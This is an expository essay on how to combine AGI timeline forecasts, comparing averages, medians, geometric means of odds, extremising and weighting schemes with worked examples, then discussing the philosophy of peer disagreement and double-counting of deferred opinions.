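The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are sorted from lowest to highest, or the midpoint of the middle two if their number is even. Here it is Ben's 15%.

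The geometric mean of odds requires converting each probability *p* to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Ana's odds are 1.22, Ben's are 0.176 and Carl's are 0.031. The pooled odds are the *n*th root of the product of all *n* odds, here the cube root of 0.00667, which is 0.188. Converting these odds *o* back to a probability, *o* / (1 + *o*), gives about 16%. Many papers call this method averaging log-odds, because logarithms turn the multiplication into addition.

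Now suppose Carl becomes surer of himself and says 0.1%.

| Method | 55%, 15% and 3% | 55%, 15% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 24% | 23% |
| Median | 15% | 15% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 16% | 6% |

When Carl lowers his forecast from 3% to 0.1%, the median doesn't change because his forecast was already the lowest. The average falls by about one percentage point, which is the most Carl could lower it, since he started at 3% and his forecast has a one-third weight. The geometric mean falls by almost two-thirds, because Carl's odds fall by a factor of 31, and the cube root of 31 is a little over 3.

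The geometric mean's sensitivity to Carl's 0.1% is a strength if he knows something the others don't and means the number literally, because the group should then move a long way towards it. It is a fault if he typed a small number to mean "surely not", because the forecast then depends heavily on a number he chose carelessly.

People who only want to know whether AGI is more likely than not may never notice the difference. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* that, with two forecasters, the average and the geometric mean always fall on the same side of 50%. But decisions about AGI often depend on lower thresholds. A government with a 20% threshold for preparing would start if it used Ana, Ben and Carl's average, but not if it used their median.

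### What each formula assumes

To find out when each rule is correct, Tammet and colleagues invented situations in which they knew how the forecasts had come about, calculated the right answer, and checked which rule gave it.

Averaging is right when the forecasts describe alternative cases and only one case applies. For example, if a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts, and the two readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. Averaging would likewise be right for AGI forecasts if Ana, Ben and Carl each had a theory of AI progress, one of the theories was right, and nobody could tell which.

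If two people instead have separate evidence about the same case, averaging their forecasts gives too little weight to the combined evidence. Suppose both start at 50% and each reaches 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, through evidence the other hasn't seen. Multiplying their odds gives 16 to 1, or about 94%, while averaging gives 80%.

The geometric mean would also give 80% here. It is exact if the two people have separate evidence but both report log-odds twice as large as they should, because halving the sum cancels the exaggeration. It is also exact if both rely on the same evidence, though they should then agree anyway.

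The geometric mean has some practical support. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with every forecaster weighted equally, its average logarithmic penalty was 0.410, compared with 0.418 for the median and 0.439 for the simple average (lower is better). But those questions all resolved within a few years, and forecasters are more likely to know different facts from one another on ordinary questions than on AGI timelines.

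The geometric mean also gives the same result whether a shared update is applied before or after pooling. If everyone learns something that doubles their odds, the pooled forecast is 27% in either order. The average gives 39% if the forecasts are pooled first and 34% if each person's odds are doubled first, which looks like a plain inconsistency.

Critics of the geometric mean reasonably reply that news usually surprises some forecasters more than others, and that those who saw it coming deserve more weight afterwards. A weighted average that makes this adjustment is also consistent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the average for someone who has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. The average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean is 3.2%.

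For AGI timelines, the average seems the better default. The people who disagree have mostly seen the same benchmark results and revenue figures, but they differ over which theory explains them. This is much closer to the Cambridge case than to a case where two people have separate evidence.

### Averaging dates

Since a timeline covers many years, one can either fix a year and pool the forecasters' probabilities of AGI by that year, or fix a probability and pool the dates by which they think AGI is that likely.

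Suppose Ana's median date for AGI is 2030, Ben's is 2040 and Carl's is 2060. The average of these dates is 2043. They put the probability of AGI by 2040 at 95%, 50% and 13%, which average to 53%, so averaging their probabilities instead gives a median shortly before 2040.

The gap becomes very large if one person's forecast is extreme. If Carl moves his median to 2500, the average date becomes 2190, more than a century after Ana and Ben's dates, but the averaged probability for 2040 can't fall below 48%, whatever probability he gives. And if Carl thinks AGI will probably never arrive, he has no median date, so the three dates can't be averaged.

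This happened in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The median answer for the time until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 70 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean, which Adamczewski lists as about 784,000 years.

Averaging dates makes sense if everyone is estimating the same thing with independent errors, like visitors to a fair guessing the weight of an ox. It works poorly when people hold rival theories. If one person is sure of 2030 and another is sure of 2050, the average date is 2040, a year both of them rule out. Averaging their probabilities instead gives 2030 and 2050 a 50% chance each.

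The median gives the same curve in either direction. For Ana, Ben and Carl, that curve is Ben's.

### Extremising

When people have separate evidence, the average of their forecasts tends to be too close to 50%, so many forecasters move it further away, which is called extremising. The usual method multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1, which is the same as raising the pooled odds to that power. With a factor of 1.5, the group's odds of 0.188 become 0.082, so its probability falls from 16% to 8%.

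Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain why this can help. Each forecast combines what the forecaster has learned with a starting point that all the forecasters share. Averaging counts that starting point once for each forecaster, when it should count only once.

In one model of loan defaults, two experts start by treating every default rate as equally likely, and each then looks at two past loans. One sees two defaults and gives the next borrower a 75% chance of defaulting. The other sees one default and gives a 50% chance. The average of their forecasts is 62.5%.

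If two forecasters looked at four different loans between them and three defaulted, the correct forecast is 67%. If one of the defaulting loans was in both their files, they saw only three loans and two defaults, and the correct forecast is 60%. Their two opinions are the same in both cases, but the correct forecast is above their average in the first and below it in the second. Lichtendahl and colleagues call the downward correction anti-extremising.

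*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports that the average of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising, because the members have already shared what they know. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that extremising helps most when forecasters' information overlaps little. People who forecast AGI read the same METR charts, listen to the same podcasts and quote one another's essays, so it seems better not to extremise their average.

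Moving a forecast "away from 50%" also doesn't always make it bolder. It rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about one day in ten, so a 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% forecast, although 40% is closer to 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues therefore measure extremising from the base rate. If *b* is the log-odds of the base rate and *m* is the average of the forecasters' log-odds, the extremised forecast has log-odds of *b* + *γ*(*m* − *b*), where *γ* is the extremising factor.

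For Ana, Ben and Carl, the base rate makes an enormous difference, even with the factor fixed at 1.5:

| Base rate for AGI by 2030 | Geometric mean | After extremising |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 8% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 5% | 16% | 26% |

Extremising can halve an AGI forecast or raise it by two-thirds, depending on the base rate assumed. Nobody can check that base rate because AGI has never arrived before, whereas the base rate for rain in Phoenix comes from decades of records.

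The extremising factor is also hard to choose. On resolved Metaculus questions, extremising the geometric mean by a factor of about 1.5 improved its score, but a factor of 2.5 worsened it. Metaculus users were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a factor that suited the older questions would have been too large for the newer ones.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis of the researcher survey

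The 2023 survey shows how much these choices matter in practice. Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities separately for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski merged the answers to both questions, resampling the FAOL answers so that each question counted equally, and took the median instead of the average.

| Milestone and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
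|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published paper gives 2116 for the middle FAOL figure.)

The new curve starts 17 years later than the commonly quoted HLMI curve and reaches the 50% mark 26 years later, but it reaches 80% seven years earlier. Merging can't explain why it reaches 80% sooner. In 2110 the averaged HLMI curve is at 80% and the averaged FAOL curve is at about 50%, so merging alone would put the combined curve near 65% that year. The switch to the median accounts for the rest of the difference.

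The median gives a steeper curve than the average because it ignores how far the minority's forecasts are from the majority's. For the early years, most researchers give FAOL almost no chance and a few give it a high one, which raises the average but not the median. For the later years, a minority whose forecasts are still near zero holds the average down after the median has moved close to 100%.

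In the raw answers from people who gave probabilities for FAOL, the mean chance within 20 years was 12%, while the median was 2%. Someone deciding whether to prepare for early automation would reach very different conclusions from those two numbers. The mean is the better guide if the minority who gave high probabilities are as likely to be right as anyone else.

Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median improves on the average as "very low". He says he chose it because it gives the same answer whether he pools years or probabilities. He is moderately confident about merging the questions. He also replaced the curves that Grace and colleagues had fitted to each person's answers, some of which fitted badly. For one researcher who had answered 90% by a certain year, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Better curves hardly changed the combined result.

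The geometric mean of odds could not combine the researchers' forecasts because many of them were 0% or 100%. A forecast of 0% has odds of 0, so a single one makes the combined forecast 0%. A single forecast of 100% makes it 100%, and if both appear, the result is undefined. When researchers gave the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) within ten years, the median answer was 0%.

Computers can store a probability as small as a billionth of a billionth, but they round a probability that close to 1 up to exactly 1. Very confident optimists would therefore have counted as certain, unlike equally confident pessimists.

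One fix is to set a floor and a ceiling on the forecasts, which statisticians call winsorising. But the result then depends heavily on the floor. If Carl says 0%, a floor of 1% gives the group a geometric mean of 11%, a floor of 0.1% gives 6%, and a floor of 0.01% gives 3%. Adamczewski found that the ordinary average of the survey answers roughly matched a geometric mean with a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 90%. He considers those limits extreme, because the survey had asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

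### Uncertainty within people and between them

An averaged distribution is wide both because each person is unsure and because people disagree. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is the sum of one part from each source.

Suppose person *i* expects AGI at an average date of *μ*ᵢ, with a standard deviation of *σ*ᵢ, and *μ* is the average of everyone's *μ*ᵢ. The variance of the averaged distribution is

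average of *σ*ᵢ² + average of (*μ*ᵢ − *μ*)².

This follows because drawing a date from the averaged distribution is the same as picking a person at random and then drawing from that person's distribution. For person *i*, the average squared date is *σ*ᵢ² + *μ*ᵢ². Averaging this over everyone and subtracting *μ*² gives the variance of the averaged distribution, which is the average of *σ*ᵢ², plus the average of *μ*ᵢ², minus *μ*². The last two terms together equal the average squared distance of the individual means from *μ*.

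| | Mean date | Standard deviation | Variance | Squared distance from 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2032 | 4 years | 16 | 169 |
| Ben | 2041 | 9 years | 81 | 16 |
| Carl | 2062 | 18 years | 324 | 289 |
| Average | 2045 | – | 140 | 158 |

The total variance is 298, so the standard deviation is about 17 years. Personal uncertainty accounts for 47% of the variance and disagreement for the other 53%.

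The LEAP panel's real forecasts divide in almost the same way. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all questions that allowed a range, uncertainty within individual experts made up 49% of the total variance and disagreement between them made up 51%. Members of the public were more confident relative to how much they disagreed, with individual uncertainty making up only 37% of the variance.

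Leaving out either the disagreement between experts or each expert's own uncertainty makes the future look more predictable than the panel thinks it is. When experts forecast the share of American work hours assisted by AI in 2030, the middle half of their best guesses ran from 9% to 30%, and a typical expert's own middle range ran from 9% to 28%. The middle half of the pooled distribution, which includes both sources of uncertainty, ran from 7% to 35%. If the two sources contribute equally to the variance, ignoring one makes the standard deviation about 30% too small.

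The split is less exact than it looks because LEAP asked for only three points on each person's distribution. Murphy and colleagues had to fit a curve to supply the tails, which affect variance more than the rest of the distribution does. Also, if someone thinks AGI may never arrive, their distribution of arrival dates has no finite mean or variance, so the split works only for the dates people would give assuming AGI does arrive.

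Averaging can also make the pooled distribution too wide. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) cites a proof that averaging two calibrated forecasts has this effect. If Ana's and Ben's 80% intervals each contain the truth 80% of the time, the pooled 80% interval will contain it more than 80% of the time. Murphy and colleagues give the same warning about their own pooled curves. For AGI, a distribution that is too wide may be safer than one that is too narrow, since there is little reason to trust most people's intervals.

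### Giving some people more weight

So far each person has counted equally. A weighted average multiplies each forecast by a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The obvious source of weights is past performance, and the best-known method is the one Roger Cooke published in 1991:

1. Every expert answers a set of test questions to which the organiser knows the answers, or soon will. For each one the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.
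2. A calibration score measures how plausible it is that a well-calibrated expert would have produced that pattern of hits and misses.
3. An information score rewards narrow ranges.
4. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and it is zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

Suppose Ana gives 20 narrow ranges and the truth falls outside 8 of them. Ben gives wider ranges and misses 2 of 20, as a calibrated expert would on average. A calibrated expert would have about a one in 2,400 chance of missing 8 or more, so Ana's calibration score is close to zero, and her narrow ranges can't make up for it. If Ben then gets 70% of the weight and Carl 30%, the pooled chance of AGI by 2030 falls from 24% to 11%.

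The method depends on finding test questions that require the same skill as the real question, and nobody knows whether questions about benchmark scores or company revenue require the skill needed to forecast AGI timelines.

Bayesian weights need no separate test. Each person's weight starts at some value, and after every resolved question it grows in proportion to the probability that person gave to what actually happened. Suppose Ana and Carl start equal and have forecast three events:

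| Event | Ana | Carl | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 30% | Yes |
| Second | 50% | 20% | Yes |
| Third | 70% | 40% | No |

Ana gave these results a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.09. Carl gave them 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.036. Ana's weight is therefore 2.5 times Carl's, or 71% to 29%. This raises their pooled forecast for AGI by 2030 from 29%, with equal weights, to 40%.

Multiplying overstates Ana's lead if the three events were all part of one surprise, as the AI questions in the 2022 tournament may have been. Taking the cube root of 2.5 reduces her advantage to about 1.4, which makes the pooled forecast 33%.

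The passage of time also changes Bayesian weights. Ana gives a 45% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2030, Ben 85% and Carl 97%. If it doesn't, their weights go from a third each to 20%, 37% and 43%. The group's chance of AGI by 2040 is then 37%, compared with 47% if the weights had stayed equal, even though nobody has changed their mind. If AGI does arrive by the end of 2030, Ana's weight rises to 75%.

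Bayesian weighting was designed for statistical models and assumes that one of them is true. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) distinguishes this from choosing the weights that make the combined forecast score best. The difference matters when no forecaster is quite right. If Ana kept her 1.4-fold advantage for 20 questions, Bayesian weighting would give her 99.8% of the weight, even if she and Carl were both badly wrong about AGI.

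With enough data, a computer can learn the weights directly. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) does this for groups of language models, using their past forecasts, and Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted their formula to a million home loans. AGI forecasters have far fewer results to learn from. With little data, estimated weights reflect a lot of luck, which is one reason simple averages often do as well as more complex methods.

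Giving more weight to recent forecasts requires no record of each person's accuracy. On the Metaculus questions, it cut the average's penalty from 0.439 to 0.392, a bigger improvement than switching to the geometric mean. Since AGI forecasts moved so much during 2026, an old forecast may no longer reflect what the forecaster believes.

### How many independent opinions there are

A thousand forecasters who all read the same essay are not a thousand pieces of evidence. If the errors of *n* people all have the same variance, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of

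*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. The formula comes from the variance of an average. With independent errors of variance *σ*², it is *σ*²/*n*. Correlation adds a term for every pair of people and raises it to *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*.

| People | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,714 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

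The last row is the number of researchers who answered the HLMI question in 2023. The effective number never exceeds 1/*ρ*, however large the group. With a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 people to 1,714 adds almost nothing to it. A big survey measures the average opinion of researchers very precisely, but that precision doesn't carry over to the date of AGI.

The correlation *ρ* in the formula is between forecasters' errors, and a wide spread of opinion doesn't show that it is low. Forecasters can disagree by decades and still all predict a date that is too late. Nobody can estimate *ρ* for AGI until the arrival date is known, but most forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, which suggests that *ρ* is well above zero.

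Adding one outsider to a group of forecasters can improve the combined forecast more than adding many insiders. Ten colleagues whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. Adding someone whose errors are independent of theirs should raise that to 2.6, but giving all eleven equal weight raises it to only 1.9. Averaging within each cluster of similar forecasters first, and then weighting the clusters by their effective size, works better.

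The same expression appears in the extremising formula. For interchangeable experts, the weights that Lichtendahl and colleagues derive add up to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is now the correlation between the experts' information. The total is 1 when the experts all have the same information, so the formula does not extremise, and *n* when they share only the base rate, so each expert's evidence counts in full.

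### Pooling people and pooling scenarios

One person can also combine forecasts for several scenarios. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 30% chance that AI research will soon accelerate itself, a 50% chance that progress will continue steadily, and a 20% chance that current methods lack something essential. She puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 55% in the first case, 15% in the second and 3% in the third. Her overall forecast has to be the weighted average, 0.3 × 55 + 0.5 × 15 + 0.2 × 3, or about 25%.

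If she lowers the last figure from 3% to 0.1%, her forecast drops to 24%. A weighted geometric mean would have dropped from 18% to 10%. That larger drop is a mistake, because the third scenario has only a 20% chance of being true, and a lower chance of AGI in that scenario doesn't affect the chance of AGI in the other two. The scenarios must not overlap, though, and together they must cover every possibility.

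Pooling several models built by one person is riskier than it looks, because the models usually share inputs. For example, Kokotajlo chose the main parameters for all three of the AI Futures Project's methods, so their agreement may be little more evidence than one person's opinion.

People are harder to classify than scenarios because each has usually weighed several scenarios already and heard the others' arguments. Toby Ord nevertheless suggests in an essay for Forethought that one could "do a lot worse" than mixing the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil. This treats each person's forecast as a theory with an equal chance of being right, which is crude but reasonable when nobody knows who is right. The three forecasters' current distributions would be a better basis for a mixture made now.

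The choice of whose forecasts to include can change the result far more than the choice of formula for combining them. If we take Kokotajlo's November chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 as 50%, and Erdil's as 20%, the average is 35% and the geometric mean of odds gives 33%. Adding a third person who says 1% lowers the average to 24% and the geometric mean to 12%.

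## How far to move towards people who disagree

Someone with no opinion about AGI can simply average other people's forecasts. A forecaster who has studied the question has a harder choice, because one of the forecasts is their own, and it is the only one whose reasoning they know first-hand. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at a little over 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. Each knows the other's arguments well. They could both move to 35%, both keep their current forecasts, or do something in between.

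Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over how to respond to disagreement, mostly using examples about horse races and restaurant bills. Much depends on who counts as your epistemic peer. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) gives a definition that suits forecasters. Someone is your peer on a question if, before working through it, you would expect the two of you to be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed.

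### Splitting the difference

On the equal-weight view, you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own. David Christensen, who defends this view, imagines two friends working out their shares of a restaurant bill. They have been equally reliable in the past, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has any reason to favour an answer just because it is their own.

Elga supports the view by asking what would happen if you favoured your own answers. In his example, you and a friend judge a long series of close horse races, and nobody tells you which horses won. Whenever you disagree, you give yourself a 70% chance of being right. After a hundred disagreements, you would conclude that you had been right in about seventy of them and were clearly the better judge. It would be absurd to conclude this without seeing a single result, even if you really are the better judge.

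The equal-weight view still lets you dismiss some answers. If your friend says each person owes $450, which is more than the whole table's bill, you don't have to move halfway towards their answer. Elga's explanation is that, before doing the sum, you would have said your friend had probably made the mistake if their answer struck you as insane.

Many people on both sides of the AGI debate find the other side's dates absurd. But Elga argues that if your friend finds your answer just as absurd, and each of you has been wrong in about half of such disagreements, you should again treat both answers as equally likely to be right. Neither side's sense of what is absurd has a good record. Some sceptics thought it absurd that AI would soon solve famous open problems, and some enthusiasts thought it obvious that radiologists would soon be out of work.

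The usual objection to giving opponents equal weight is that it would leave us with no convictions, since clever people disagree about almost everything interesting. Elga replies that real opponents are seldom peers. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Even setting aside her reasoning about abortion itself, Ann thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right half the time. If they disagreed about 5,243,324 × 922 instead, Ann could judge Beth's reliability from her record at arithmetic.

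Disagreement about AGI timelines falls somewhere between disagreement about abortion and disagreement about arithmetic. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about many related questions, such as how well benchmarks predict usefulness and how much a shortage of chips would slow research. Each could say that the other keeps getting these wrong. Unlike Ann and Beth, they can check some of their answers against events. Erdil has had to bring his dates forward several times, and events have moved more slowly than Kokotajlo's scenario. Neither has a good enough record to stop treating the other as roughly a peer.

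### Counting the evidence as well as the people

On a steadfast view, you may keep your opinion even after a peer disagrees. Some philosophers who hold this view think people may give their own judgement extra weight. Others think that whoever has read the evidence correctly may keep their opinion and the other person should change theirs.

Thomas Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, is sympathetic to another reason for staying put, that the same evidence may permit a range of opinions. If 70% and 65% are both reasonable readings of the data, it is hard to see why either person has to move. The evidence about AGI surely permits some range, since nobody could defend 31% against 33%. But the argument is much less convincing for a gap as wide as 20% to 50%.

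Kelly nevertheless rejects the idea that someone who has read the evidence correctly can ignore everyone else. He describes a mathematician who proves a conjecture. Her proof is sound, but one colleague after another examines it independently and declares it unsound. It would be unreasonable for her to stay practically certain of the proof, because she can't be sure from her own reasoning alone that she hasn't made a mistake.

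He himself holds the total-evidence view, on which what you should believe depends both on the original evidence and on how other people have responded to it. He objects that splitting the difference throws the original evidence away. Suppose a home-made machine and a colleague are each right about tomorrow's rain 70% of the time. Both predictions are evidence about rain, so it would be odd to let the colleague's override all other evidence while treating the machine's as one clue among many. If the evidence strongly favours a claim and two equally good judges disagree about it, both should end up less confident than the evidence alone would make them, but still on the side it favours. As more peers give independent opinions, those opinions count for more and eventually outweigh the original evidence.

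On Kelly's view, whichever of Kokotajlo and Erdil has interpreted the evidence better can move less than halfway towards the other. Unfortunately, the one who has interpreted it worse will feel entitled to do the same. The view is more useful as a reminder that METR's measurements and the companies' revenue still matter even once everyone's opinion is known. It also implies that opinions should count most where other evidence is scarce, and there is very little evidence on how much ability AGI requires.

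The equal-weight view has trouble with disagreement about itself. Brian Weatherson points out that philosophers dispute the view. Someone who moved halfway towards every peer who rejected it would soon stop following it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that a fully conciliatory view gives incoherent advice here, and recommends moving towards peers on many matters, but not on how to respond to disagreement.

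It is also hard to turn "equal weight" into a rule for probabilities. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, show that the most obvious formulas are untenable for a Bayesian, someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. Simple averaging, for instance, can imply that two events are related when neither forecaster thinks they are. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to chips staying plentiful and 80% to AI learning on the job, and considers these unrelated, so the chance of both is 64%. Another also considers them unrelated but gives 20% to each, so the chance of both is 4%. If they average their probabilities, they give 50% to each event and 34% to both, but the chance of both would be 25% if the events were unrelated.

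### What Aumann's theorem assumes

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out lasting disagreement. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises it, if rational Bayesian agents have identical priors, and their posteriors and rationality are common knowledge, their posteriors must be identical. A prior is a probability before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

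Ideal agreement needn't lie in the middle, and nobody can find it without knowing where everyone started. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 50% for AGI by some date, then see separate pieces of evidence. Ana announces 80% and Ben announces 40%. Each can infer that Ana's evidence was 4 to 1 in favour and Ben's was 3 to 2 against. Combining the two gives odds of 8 to 3, so both move to 73%. But if they had both started at 10%, the same announcements would mean that Ana's evidence was 36 to 1 in favour and Ben's was 6 to 1 in favour. They would then both move to 96%, higher than either had announced.

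AGI forecasters don't share a prior. Some start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and others start from what happened when humans became more intelligent than other animals. Their honest posteriors aren't common knowledge either, since company heads may adjust their public forecasts with investors in mind. AI researchers also aren't ideal Bayesians, because a change in a question's wording moved their median answer by decades.

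So the theorem doesn't show that people who go on disagreeing about AGI are irrational or dishonest. It does suggest asking, when someone's forecast surprises you, whether they had a different starting point or know something you don't. If they know something you don't, you have a clear reason to move towards their forecast. Otherwise, you first have to decide whether their starting point is better than yours.

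### Modesty and the case against it

Gregory Lewis goes further than Elga in his 2017 essay "In defence of epistemic modesty". He thinks that on nearly any question you should work out who is best placed to know, weigh their opinions and adopt the result. Your own view is just one more opinion, usually not an important one. Experts can be biased or mistaken, but so can you, and you are rarely in a better position to notice.

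Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book published the same year. He first asks whether anyone gains by getting the answer right. Share prices are hard to beat because people who spot an error can make money from it. The Bank of Japan's officials didn't suffer for being wrong, so Yudkowsky thought he could tell that they were keeping money too tight. He also objects to giving up a sound judgement merely because a crank would defend a bad one in the same words. People who are awake don't have to doubt it just because a dreamer may be unable to tell that they are dreaming.

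A modest person who wants a date for AGI has to choose whom to defer to, because the surveyed researchers, LEAP's experts and the Metaculus crowd give different dates. This choice takes most of the effort, and it is hard to make without some opinions about AI.

The respondents to the big surveys fairly clearly fail Yudkowsky's test. No AI researcher's career depends on predicting AGI accurately, and few of those who answered had thought about it much. Karnofsky also wrote in *AI Timelines* (2021) that no field of experts on the question existed. He compared relying on AI researchers to forecast AGI to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. They know part of the picture, but forecasting is a different activity. He also warned that anyone who always waits for a robust consensus will never be among the first to notice something important.

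The situation has improved since then. METR, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project now work on these questions full-time, although Sarma and colleagues still describe the infrastructure for forecasting AGI as immature. You can therefore reasonably disagree with the average AI researcher about timelines after studying them carefully, but you need stronger reasons to disagree confidently with the few dozen people who have studied them for years. Yudkowsky's test can show that a group's answer is unreliable without showing that yours is better, and an amateur forecaster gets no more feedback about AGI than the experts do.

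### Ord's argument for a broad distribution

Toby Ord's essay for Forethought applies the idea of peers directly to AI timelines. His main argument has three premises:

1. Many very smart and informed people disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.
2. When you disagree with a peer, the peer sees things more clearly than you about half the time.
3. These people come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is in a good position to judge.

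A narrow forecast gives almost no chance that people who disagree with it are right. Ord concludes that if they are often right, your distribution should be broad. He adds that most of them have broad distributions themselves. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

The premise that informed people disagree is plainly true, even after allowing for different definitions. The premise about peers is true almost by definition if "peer" has Elga's meaning, so what matters is who counts as a peer. Most researchers who answer a survey in a few minutes probably don't. Among people who have worked on the question for years, track records give little reason to rank one camp above the other. The premise about peers therefore holds roughly for a few dozen people, not for thousands.

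The weakest premise is the one about different fields, because people in a field learn from one another. Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between two kinds of truth, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. Counting these philosophers would show little more than that two departments disagreed. Similarly, many people with short AGI timelines have worked at the same few organisations, and many sceptics had the same kind of training, which taught them to distrust the same methods.

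Even if a thousand opinions amount to only five or six separate ones, that doesn't justify a narrow forecast, because those five or six still disagree by decades. Ord's argument depends on there being several serious views, which there are, and not on how many people hold them.

Ord's conclusion still holds, but it resolves less of the disagreement than it seems to. His distribution and Kokotajlo's were both broad in spring 2026, yet Kokotajlo gave even odds of reaching his milestone by 2030, while Ord gave about a one in five chance of reaching his within five years. The different milestones explain part of that gap, but only judging the arguments could close the rest.

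A broad forecast can also hide a failure to judge the arguments. Someone who has weighed every argument and someone who has read none might draw the same curve. But the person who has weighed them can give one median for a world where AI research accelerates itself and another for a world where chips hold it back, and can say how likely each world is. Their curve should also move when evidence arrives. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed should have raised almost anyone's estimate of the chance of AGI in the next few years, if only slightly, so someone whose forecast stayed exactly the same throughout 2026 was probably not following the evidence.

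### One detailed model against many generalists

Some people who study AI closely object to giving generalists much weight. Skilled generalists forecast elections and wars well, where ordinary knowledge of people and institutions helps, but that knowledge is little help in working out how a machine might learn on the job. On this view, one person with a detailed model of how AGI would work deserves more weight than many good forecasters without one.

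There is some evidence for this, since AI experts beat superforecasters on the AI questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament. But a detailed model can also be badly wrong, as the AI Futures Model was about this year's speed-up at Anthropic. Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, published in 2005, found that those who explained everything through one big idea made worse forecasts than those who drew on many.

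A more basic problem with the objection is that people with detailed models disagree with one another. Erdil co-authored GATE, a model that combines AI progress with its effects on the economy, and he expects full automation around 2040. LeCun has published a design for an intelligent machine, and he thinks the leading companies are on the wrong path. Having a detailed model is a good reason to give Kokotajlo, Erdil and LeCun more weight than a survey, but it isn't a reason to believe one of them over the others, since all three have one.

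### Counting one opinion many times

Forecasters who defer to one another create a problem for everyone who uses their forecasts. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each read the evidence independently and arrived at 55%, 15% and 3% for AGI by the end of 2030. Ana publishes first. Ben respects her and moves halfway to her forecast before publishing his. Carl then averages the two published forecasts with his own.

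| | Own impression | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 55% | 55% |
| Ben | 15% | 35% |
| Carl | 3% | 31% |
| Average | 24% | 40% |

A newcomer who averages the published forecasts gets 40%. Ana's impression has two-thirds of the weight in that average, because it counts once directly, again through Ben, and again through Carl, but the newcomer thinks that the three contributed equally. This overcounting happens even though nobody has behaved unreasonably. If Ana sees that the others have moved towards her and takes this as confirmation, she will make it worse.

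Investment can create a similar loop. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing most in AI often make the most aggressive forecasts. The forecasts justify the spending, and outsiders then treat the spending as independent evidence that the forecasts are right.

Forecasters should report two numbers so that others don't count the same opinion twice. The first is their impression, which is what they would believe from their own reading of the evidence, and the second is their final view, after giving other people's opinions the weight they deserve. Lewis draws this distinction in his defence of modesty, and some forecasters already publish figures close to their impressions to avoid double counting. People who combine forecasts should use the impressions, while each forecaster should bet and plan on their final view.

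The separation is never complete, because people form their impressions while talking to colleagues and reading the same essays. People may also be bolder when reporting an impression than when giving a number they had to bet on. Even so, two imperfect numbers are more useful to a newcomer than a single number that mixes the two in a way nobody can undo.

### An attempt to find the cruxes

A long, careful conversation should bring people together if they disagree only because they haven't understood each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute arranged such a conversation about the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Although the subject was risk, a large part of the disagreement turned out to be about timing.

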